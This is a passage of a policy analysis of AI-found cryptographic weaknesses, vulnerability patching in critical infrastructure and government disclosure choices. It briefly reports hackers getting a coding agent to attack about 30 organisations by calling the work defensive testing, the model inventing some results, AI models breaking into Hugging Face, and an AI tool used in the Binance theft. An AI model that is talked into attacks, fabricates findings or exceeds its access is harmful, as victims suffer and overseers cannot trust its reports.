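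Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack's running time at roughly *n* to the power poly(*k*) · log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. With *k* fixed, the time grows far more slowly as *n* increases than cryptographers had believed possible. But the growth rate alone doesn't determine how long the attack takes at a particular size. At the sizes NIST chose, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they are still hopelessly slow. NIST's standards also fix *n* at 256 and increase *k* for extra strength,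 so the slow growth in *n* doesn't apply to them directly.

The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. It found that Anthropic's papers contain no faster attack for ordinary computers. In a footnote, it says a separate OpenAI result in complexity theory gives ordinary computers a slight theoretical speed-up against structured lattices. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that its findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

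The government's warnings came two days later and were about a different issue. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use. The guidance includes no claim that anyone has broken these methods, and none had been approved for such networks. For equipment that can't yet move to post-quantum methods, the NSA accepts larger versions of older ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

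The NSA's advisory was guarded enough that experts disagreed about what it meant. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared what the NSA wanted removed with what it allowed and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no progress on those.

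In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies didn't name the method, but the *New York Times* did on 7 December, citing unnamed sources. According to the summary of that report in Tangermann (2026), *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, the weakness affects only a weaker version of elliptic curves, and an attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer.

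| | Confirmed by the companies or agencies | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | A weaker version of elliptic curves, probably the 256-bit ones |
| Finders | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic first, then OpenAI, which replicated the result |
| Date | "In recent months" | Anthropic by October, OpenAI in November |
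| Severity | No immediate and widespread threat | A practical threat that needs no quantum computer |

The two columns fit together well, and the NSA's choice of stopgaps supports the right-hand one. Still, the severity of the weakness is the most important unknown, and nobody who knows it has published it. A method that costs $100 million per key would threaten targets like an embassy, but hardly anyone else.

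### Was the leader first, and for how long?

American companies were the first to report these weaknesses, but others may have found them earlier. The flaws have always been in the mathematics, and a foreign intelligence service that had found one would keep quiet. Outsiders also can't rule out that the NSA already knew. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes) examines the puzzling wording and timing of the agency's August 2015 statement calling for a move to post-quantum cryptography. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Andy Wang, 2026) builds on that puzzle. In 2015 the agency dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved list but kept P-384 and brought back 3,072-bit RSA, and it now accepts the latter two as stopgaps.

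That is suggestive, but an agency that only wanted a bigger safety margin for top-secret files might have made the same choice. If Andy Wang is right, the companies' contribution was to tell the owners about the weakness, which matters more to the owners than who found it first.

The second condition for a lead to protect a system is that adversaries don't obtain or rediscover the weakness in the meantime. The best evidence on rediscovery is that two laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months. A single success might be explained by luck or a brilliant researcher, and a rival could wait years for the same luck. A second success suggests that any laboratory with a good enough model will find something if it looks. In that case, the finding stays exclusive for about as long as the AI lead lasts, which is six to nine months on most estimates. Andy Wang likewise expects a Chinese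 model to find the same result within "months to a year".

There is reason to discount this evidence. If OpenAI "replicated" the result rather than finding it "separately", it knew there was something to find, and a mathematician who knows that a proof exists searches with more confidence than one who doesn't. Even if OpenAI knew nothing, the two companies train similar models on similar data and hire from the same small group of people, so their success is weaker evidence about what a laboratory in Hangzhou could do than two unrelated successes would be.

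But rivals now also know that a weakness exists and that an AI model can find it, and they can read the NSA's list as closely as Valsorda did. The guidance gives them a hint, like the patch for the waterworks' pumps. The weights of the models that made the discovery would also be worth stealing, and the two companies wrote that they have tightened security around the weights.

However, the lead in this skill may be larger than the general lead, since Chinese models have been weaker at research mathematics than at coding. Even after learning a method, a country short of chips will have to choose its targets if the attack needs a great deal of computing for each key. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the time until an adversary can attack at least some targets, but it could be much too short or much too long.

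### Why replacement takes years

Governments have long urged this migration. The NSA followed its 2015 statement in 2023 by joining CISA and NIST in telling organisations to prepare and warning them about data that must stay secret for long periods. The June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (cited as Executive Order 14412 in NSA, 2026), sets deadlines of 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures and 2035 for the rest. The first two deadlines fall on 31 December, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

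Each agency must also appoint someone to lead the work. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), mentions a pilot project that the Commerce Department must complete by the end of 2027. So under the June plan, a rival nine months behind would catch up about six months before the government finished its pilot. The order's stated policy is to help the owners of private critical infrastructure with their transitions.

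Networks that handle secrets are on a faster schedule. Under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's current list of approved methods, new equipment for these networks must generally support the post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Equipment already in service can follow later.

The new mathematics is ready, and good software for it is free. Finding every place that uses the old mathematics is harder. An electricity company may use elliptic curves in its website, staff cards, meters and a control system whose supplier has gone out of business, and have no list of these uses. Both ends of a connection have to change before either can drop the old method. The new methods also take more space. An Ed25519 signature, which uses a 256-bit curve, takes 64 bytes, while a signature from the middle version of ML-DSA takes 3,309. The difference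 is negligible for a server, but a chip in a bank card might not have enough memory, and the card would then have to be replaced.

The change goes much faster where a few companies control both ends of the connection. Browser makers update their programs every few weeks, and most people never notice. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries data for millions of websites. That is encouraging, but it covers only key agreement. Websites prove their identity with signatures, which the web has barely begun to change.

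### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for whether a migration will be in time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. The data are at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The last message sent under the old method shows why. The owner sends it at time *y*, when the migration is almost done, and needs it to stay secret until *y* + *x*. An adversary who has recorded it can read it from time *z*. If *z* comes before *y* + *x*, the secret gets out too early.

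For data that need no lasting secrecy, *x* is zero and the test is only whether the repair comes before the adversary can exploit the weakness. This is the same comparison as *R* < *W* for the water pumps. Encryption adds the term *x* because a repair makes a pump safe but doesn't stop an adversary from reading messages that were already sent.

Suppose we count from the beginning of October 2026, by which time Anthropic reportedly knew of the weakness. With a lead of six to nine months, *z* is between 0.5 and 0.75 years, so a rival would catch up between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are bringing their migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, which makes their *y* at most 0.75. The secrecy periods below are only illustrations, and the hospital is assumed to finish migrating at the end of 2035, the outer limit for federal agencies.

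| Data | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code at one of the two laboratories | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unpublished research at the same laboratory | 5 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| One-time login code on a top-priority federal system | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Diplomatic message on the same system | 25 | 4.25 | 29.25 |
| Patient's record at a hospital that finishes in 2035 | 50 | 9.25 | 59.25 |

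Only the laboratory's login code would be secured before the lead ends, and only if the lead lasts the full nine months. If it lasts six, even a company that found the weakness itself and is moving "aggressively" would finish three months late, although both companies say they will finish their critical systems earlier. Securing the federal login code would require a lead of more than four years, which no country has had in AI since frontier models appeared.

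The calculation is too pessimistic in treating the move to post-quantum methods as the only repair. Against this weakness, an owner can also switch a server from P-256 to P-384 as a stopgap, which often requires only new settings and a new certificate and might take weeks. If a federal agency did that by March 2027, *y* would fall from 4.25 to 0.5 years, and the login code would be safe from an adversary who needs at least six months. So a lead of months is useful to owners who can act within that time. The stopgap does not protect against future quantum computers, and Valsorda warns that attacks only get better.

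In the inequality, cutting a month from *y* helps as much as adding a month to *z*. Major efforts to extend the AI lead have brought no lasting gain since 2023. Most migration schedules run for years and had a lot of slack when Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries. The two companies found that they could cut several years from theirs once they had a reason to. Few hospitals have as many engineers, but a government that wants to keep its encrypted systems safe can probably gain more time by speeding up migration than by trying to widen the lead.

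### Traffic that somebody has already recorded

No migration can solve the problem of long secrecy periods. An owner can rearrange the inequality to find the messages at risk, which are all those sent after *z* − *x*. If an adversary gets the method in 2027 and diplomatic messages must stay secret for 25 years, the messages at risk are all those sent since 2002 that used an affected curve and that somebody recorded.

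Officials have long worried that adversaries will collect encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. The White House's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, refers to decryption "once large-scale quantum computers are operational". If the reports about elliptic curves are accurate, an adversary who has stored the right traffic may be able to start decrypting it without a quantum computer.

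The owner can then only limit the damage, by changing every password and key that ever crossed an affected connection, warning people named in old messages, or calling an agent home. These steps shorten *x*, since a stolen password is useless once it has been changed. They don't work for a medical diagnosis or a weapon design.

Modern encryption limits the harm because a browser and a website normally make a fresh pair of secret numbers for each connection and then delete them. An adversary who breaks one connection therefore has to repeat the work to break the next. If that work is expensive, he'll target ministers and engineers, and most people's old traffic will stay unread.

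This problem takes a different form for signatures. Forging a signature in 2030 is no use if every device stopped accepting that kind of signature in 2029. But the forgery would still work on a device that can't stop accepting it, such as a satellite whose makers fixed the key in the hardware.

### One repair for many countries

Encryption only works if both ends use the same method, so most of the world uses the same few. When NIST approves a standard and the browser makers adopt it, a bank customer in Nairobi gets it at about the same time as one in Chicago. After the lattice papers came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't answer to Washington, gave the same advice as CIRG: plan the migration and carry it out.

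American AI companies found the weaknesses, but anyone who migrates away from the weakened systems is protected, just as anyone who installed the Heartbleed patch was. That gives allies a good reason to welcome an American lead, but it also counts against calling the lead essential. The leader's own advantage is earlier notice and a say in what others learn.

Even China may benefit from the NSA's warning. Its national standard for public-key cryptography, SM2, also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the weakness covers 256-bit curves in general, Chinese banks and ministries have the same problem as American ones, and the NSA presumably knew it was warning them too. A method for reading foreign traffic loses much of its value once its targets stop using the weak curve, which is one reason an agency that both spies and defends might hesitate to warn anybody.

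Shared standards can also fail together. Most of those ML-KEM connections at Cloudflare pair the new method with an older one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. In browsers the older one is normally X25519, which uses a 256-bit curve. Within about a week, cryptographers had reason to lose some long-term confidence in one half of the pair and to suspect a real weakness in the other. The pair is still secure because the attack on ML-KEM is far from practical. But if ML-KEM ever fails, X25519 may no longer offer much protection.

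Before the elliptic-curve reports, CIRG recommended that engineers combine methods based on different mathematics and build systems that let them swap methods quickly. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones. In light of December's news, this looks like very good advice.

### Should the laboratories search, and should they tell?

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports caution in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories" (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). If American laboratories stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries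 can continue, and American system owners will lose the warning that the research provides. Soghoian also calls it unwise to tell laboratories to stop this research and doubts that it would work.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which quote her with approval, would rather not have the NSA limit their research. These interests don't make her argument wrong. Whether it holds depends on how soon somebody else would find the same weakness. The separate discoveries support her, at least for laboratories near the frontier. An opponent could reply that outsiders get close to the frontier partly by copying or stealing American models, so teaching those models to break codes makes the danger arrive sooner. The two companies seem to take this objection seriously, since they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop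 new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The risk of a leak is a reason to research encryption weaknesses carefully, but it is a weak argument against looking for them. An opponent could fairly point out that a weakness in a candidate like HAWK can be fixed without putting anyone at risk, whereas one in elliptic curves creates a danger for years if it leaks before owners have migrated. But the weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and many owners were not going to hurry to migrate until somebody gave them a reason.

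There is a strong case for keeping the method itself secret. Publishing it would cut *z* to nearly zero for every intelligence service and capable criminal, while *y* stayed at several years for most owners. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, because the dates would help a rival work out how good a model has to be to find the weakness.

Keeping quiet about *which* cryptography is weak is harder to justify. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, warning the public about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Yet the NSA accepts large RSA keys as a stopgap, and Andy Wang cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA isn't affected. A hospital with four engineers that uses both methods needs to know which to replace first, and on Prince's advice it might spend the spring replacing the wrong one.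 Soghoian argues that people panic without solid information, and that upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to speak, and NIST to speak for the government.

The secrecy has given little protection against the adversaries who matter most, because Valsorda could work out the likely answer from a public document within a day or so. A foreign intelligence service can surely do the same, though the hospital's engineers probably can't. The agencies could have named the weak curves and the acceptable replacements without revealing anything about how the attack works, which would have given the owners a few more days or weeks of the lead to use.

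In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat but thinks it urgent to prepare, and most of his colleagues seem to agree. To prepare well, engineers need to know which methods are still sound. A record of what the laboratories attacked without success, and how hard they tried, would help, and CIRG has asked them for one. If a model that found a weakness in elliptic curves spent months on RSA or on unstructured lattices and found none, that would be some of the best evidence anyone has for relying on those methods, and publishing it would help an attacker very little.

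## Critical infrastructure: finding flaws and repairing them

Weaknesses in encryption methods are rare, but ordinary programming mistakes turn up by the thousand, and each needs its own repair. In early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found such a mistake in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use. The encryption method was sound, but the program did not properly check certificates, the signed files that prove to a device which website or server it has reached. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attack in which an outsider could forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

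Finding the mistake didn't yet protect anybody. A person had to check that it was real, because models also report flaws that don't exist. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl. Anthropic sent him 45 reports. By early November he had looked at 34, and 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities.

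After someone confirms a flaw, the finder reports it to the program's maintainers, who in free software are often volunteers. The maintainers then write a patch, which Anthropic says takes two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. wolfSSL's maintainers have released their patch, but other products contain the library. If an electricity meter uses wolfSSL, its maker has to include the repaired library in a new version of the meter's software, and the electricity company then has to install that version on every meter.

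By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. This gives users time to update, and 45 days is plenty for a browser that updates itself.

### Why the last step takes longest

In October, *Infosecurity* magazine reported that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers already exploit, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that owners fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws over the year in devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet, which attackers often try first. Those repairs took a median of 32 days. These figures cover many kinds of organisations. Power companies, waterworks and hospitals are probably slower, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

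A water-treatment plant runs day and night, so it has no idle hours for restarting computers to install patches, as an office does. Engineers at a nuclear power station do much of their work when the reactor stops for refuelling, every 18 to 24 months. If a patch for a control computer comes out just after a stop, it may have to wait more than a year.

Operators also have good reason to be wary of updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone surgeries. A careful engineer will want to test a patch on a spare machine first, but a small waterworks may have neither a spare machine nor an engineer with time to run the test.

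Old equipment is also hard to patch. Operators buy pumps, turbines and scanners to last for decades, but the software inside goes out of date long before the machines wear out. Once the manufacturer stops supporting that software, it releases no more patches. Even with newer equipment, a hospital usually can't change a scanner's software until the manufacturer has tested and approved the change.

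In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) describes slow patching as especially risky for "operational systems with long update cycles". It advises organisations to patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, disconnect what doesn't need to be online, control who has access, and rehearse for a break-in. An operator can do all of this without a frontier model. For old equipment, disconnecting is probably the most useful step, because it works even if no patch exists.

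### What Mythos Preview found, and who had it first

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their care about security.

On 7 April, Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to search their own software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

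Few organisations in that first group came from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access, including some from these industries. One week later, Anthropic released the similarly capable Fable 5 to everyone. A water company in the second group therefore had at most a week's head start over the general public, although Fable's safeguards block much hacking work. Water companies write little of their own software, so the short head start matters less to them than whether their suppliers have searched their own software for flaws.

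Users could also lose access. Later in June, the US government required licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for everybody. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning. A hospital in an allied country can benefit from an American lead only while the US government allows it access.

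Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. Six months have now passed, so it matters how much of the repair work is finished.

### How many flaws have been repaired

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in free software. The count covers all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
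|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or unchecked | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Nobody knows how many users have installed those patches.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217 and calls the result a "staggering failure". Garrity took his figure from Anthropic's ledger, which reveals each flaw's details only when its secrecy period ends, so it probably lags behind the total of 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, likewise concludes that Anthropic's data support only part of his criticism.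 It adds that the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

Garrity's argument about the pace of repair is stronger. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches as the 90-day periods ran out. The share had not risen by November, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the November figure includes less serious flaws and many reports that maintainers had only just received.

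The backlog before that stage is larger. Anthropic had found 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. By 2 November, outside firms had checked 6,376 and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers. Even if all of those came from the May list, more than 13,000 possible flaws on it were still waiting after five months. Many will turn out to be minor or false, and the serious ones get priority. But if an AI lead lasts six to nine months, the flaws in this queue have already waited for most of it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work to people who were already overloaded.

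Waiting also weakens the second condition, that adversaries don't find the flaw in the meantime. In the ledger, 1,654 of 7,349 entries are duplicates. Some may repeat other Anthropic findings, but VulnCheck's Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. Users benefit from such a fix, but a criminal could also find the flaw during the wait and wouldn't report it.

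Repairs go much faster when the people who find the flaws also own the code. In May Anthropic began selling Claude Security, which searches a company's programs for flaws and suggests repairs. Its customers, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as the maintainers of free software had patched by November. A gap that large suggests who repairs the flaws can matter more than which model finds them, though the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty.

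More patches also mean more work for operators. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. If patches arrive faster than a hospital can test them, its backlog grows, and the faster the AI companies find flaws, the faster it grows. The hospital then has to choose which to install first, and the wrong choice could leave it open to attack.

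### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Unlike a patch, which removes one flaw, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them. Engineers have written such proofs for decades, but they take a great deal of labor. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a faster way to verify software. Working with a partner called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write proofs for 123 free software libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of more or less random inputs and watches for a crash. A fuzz test can easily miss an input that triggers a bug, whereas a proof covers every permitted input. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also found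 bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to patch them before it could complete a proof.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could never try them all.

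Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois works on proofs that software lacks such flaws, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. An adversary can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, however soon it gets a better model, so the system's owner doesn't need a lead.

Still, a proof rules out only the kind of flaw it covers. These proofs show that a test program won't crash, misuse memory or fail its own internal checks. Similar proofs would probably have missed the wolfSSL flaw, because the program ran normally while accepting a forged certificate. Claude also worked with a model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, while most servers and control computers use other chips. Old equipment, such as a pump controller, also won't be safer until somebody installs the proven version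 on it.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can test a program before anyone else has it. Mozilla, for example, can run a model on the next version of Firefox and repair the flaws it finds before releasing it. Repairs also last, and a flaw that an attacker has kept secret loses its value once owners install the patch. If defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have little left to use. Anthropic believes this could give defenders "a permanent advantage".

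Attackers can learn from the patches, as B's hackers did in the waterworks example, and AI helps them turn what they learn into a working attack. In CAISI's browser test, Kimi K3 was much worse at this than the best American models. The American lead may therefore give owners some extra time, at least against attackers who can't get past the safeguards on American models.

Defenders also adopt new tools more slowly than criminals, who can start using them the same day. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that defenders often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can put a tool into a critical system.

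An attacker may need only one unrepaired system. Suppose each of 400 waterworks independently has a 99% chance of having installed a patch. The chance that all of them have is 0.99^400, or about 2%, so an attacker who doesn't care which town to hit will almost certainly find a target.

Inside a network, however, the odds can favour the defender. An attack on the simulated company network used by CAISI and its British counterpart takes 32 steps. If an intruder has a 95% chance of getting through each step unnoticed, he has only about a 19% chance of completing all 32. A defender who keeps watch needs to catch him only once. But AI makes it cheap to try again. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that one full attempt on such a network cost about £65. The same British experts found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, but this helps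 an operator only if somebody is monitoring the network.

The balance between attackers and defenders differs from one system to another. A browser or a cloud service has a wealthy owner who can search the code for flaws and update every copy within days, so AI probably already favours its defenders. A waterworks with fifteen-year-old control equipment has none of these advantages, and AI will probably favour its attackers for the next few years. The Five Eyes agencies seem to expect something similar, writing that AI will improve defence "over time" but is already making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

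Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck has linked 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities to the company and knows of only two that anyone has exploited. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let outsiders read a site's database without logging in. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that giving defenders the model first has worked, or that attackers have enough older flaws to use. The history of Chinese break-ins supports the last explanation.

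### Break-ins while the United States led

In February 2024, American agencies disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators. It had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services during a crisis or war. The group spent more than 300 days in the network of one victim, the small public utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts.

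The White House said in December 2024 that another group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The group collected records of who called whom and listened to some calls involving people in government and politics. At one company, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers.

In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, published an advisory on the campaign that includes Salt Typhoon. They wrote that the hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen the hackers use a zero-day. One of the flaws was in Cisco equipment, and Cisco had released a patch for it in 2018. Better AI would not have helped much if operators had not installed the patch. Volt Typhoon is less clear-cut, because the group has sometimes used zero-days, which a model like Mythos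 Preview might have found first.

In October 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and others published an advisory saying that Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with links to the government, had enabled hackers to enter organisations in government, manufacturing, healthcare and information technology, in the United States and abroad. Some of these hackers use the same methods as the group Flax Typhoon. Agencies often publish such advisories long after the first break-in, so this one is weak evidence about what the newest AI models have changed.

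Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They found the same failings in the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far: unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They concluded that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That may be too confident, since OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break into the company Hugging Face in July. But poor maintenance explains much more about the large Chinese intrusions on record than a lack of AI does.

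A supporter of American leadership can fairly reply that things might have been worse with a smaller lead. Before 2025, models were too weak at finding flaws for any lead to protect the telephone companies. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. The older break-ins are therefore weak evidence of what a lead is worth now. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, in February 2026, Volt Typhoon might have had zero-days in every major operating system, and no American company would have received a warning.

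Another case partly supports this reply. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had told the model that it was doing defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though it also invented some results, and only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Because of the American lead, the attackers had a better tool than they could get at home. But Anthropic could see what they were doing because they were using its service. If they ran an open-weight model like K3 on rented chips, no AI company would be able to notice.

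This is a good reason not to fall behind China in AI, but a weaker reason to spend the next billion dollars on a wider lead when many operators still haven't replaced their old routers. If Chinese hackers can get in through a flaw from 2018, they don't need to wait for a better model, so a wider lead won't keep them out.

### When the victim's own AI lets the attacker in

Wide adoption is one way to lead in AI, but every new tool gives intruders something else to attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

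The theft followed months of preparation. Binance said the attackers used a fake job interview, a developer tool they had tampered with, and one of the exchange's own AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). These helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold the money (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by the end of October.

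Hackers can set up a fake interview and tamper with a developer tool without AI. North Korea has no known frontier model, and its hackers apparently didn't need one here. An AI assistant is useful to staff because it can read files, run programs or send messages for them. An intruder who gains control of it may be able to do the same things, and his actions may look like ordinary work.

Operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the Washington advocacy group ARI, reports that energy companies use it to plan grid maintenance and spot unusual events, and banks use it to detect fraud. ARI warns that each connection to AI gives attackers another way in. Because only a few companies make the underlying models, a weakness in one model could affect many of the systems built on it.

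The same kind of access can also stop a theft. Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A hospital or power company can avoid a problem like Binance's without giving up AI by limiting which systems an AI tool may reach and requiring a person to approve anything dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can contain the AI on its own systems without owning a frontier model.

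## Whether a government repairs a weakness or keeps it for spying

In one version of the waterworks example, country A had the better AI and found the pump flaw first, but its intelligence service kept the flaw secret, and all 400 waterworks stayed open to attack. The United States government also has to choose between repairing the real flaws it finds and keeping them secret for spying. The NSA has to both protect the government's secret networks and read foreign communications. These jobs seldom clashed in the early Cold War, when Soviet officers used Soviet cipher machines. Today a Chinese ministry and a hospital in Ohio may run the same version of Windows, so a flaw that lets the NSA into the ministry can let someone else into the hospital.

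In December 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked thousands of NSA documents, a panel appointed by President Barack Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. In 2016, the NSA instead merged the branch with its spying operations. The merger has some merit, because people who break codes are good judges of which codes are safe. But it leaves one agency to weigh its interest in defense against its interest in spying.

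### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Other departments also have a say, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In Washington, "equities" are the interests that agencies have in a decision. The process dates from about 2010, but few people had heard of it before April 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the Heartbleed flaw and used it. The NSA denied this. Michael Daniel, then Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, responded by publishing the questions that officials ask before they keep a flaw secret. The Trump White House published the full charter in November 2017.

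Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either telling the manufacturer or keeping the flaw. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board:

- Defense, including the NSA and Cyber Command
- the CIA
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- Justice, including the FBI
- Homeland Security
- State
- Treasury
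- Commerce
- Energy
- the Office of Management and Budget

Agencies have five working days to object. If they can't settle a disagreement, the board votes, and a losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government should normally tell the manufacturer within seven working days. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

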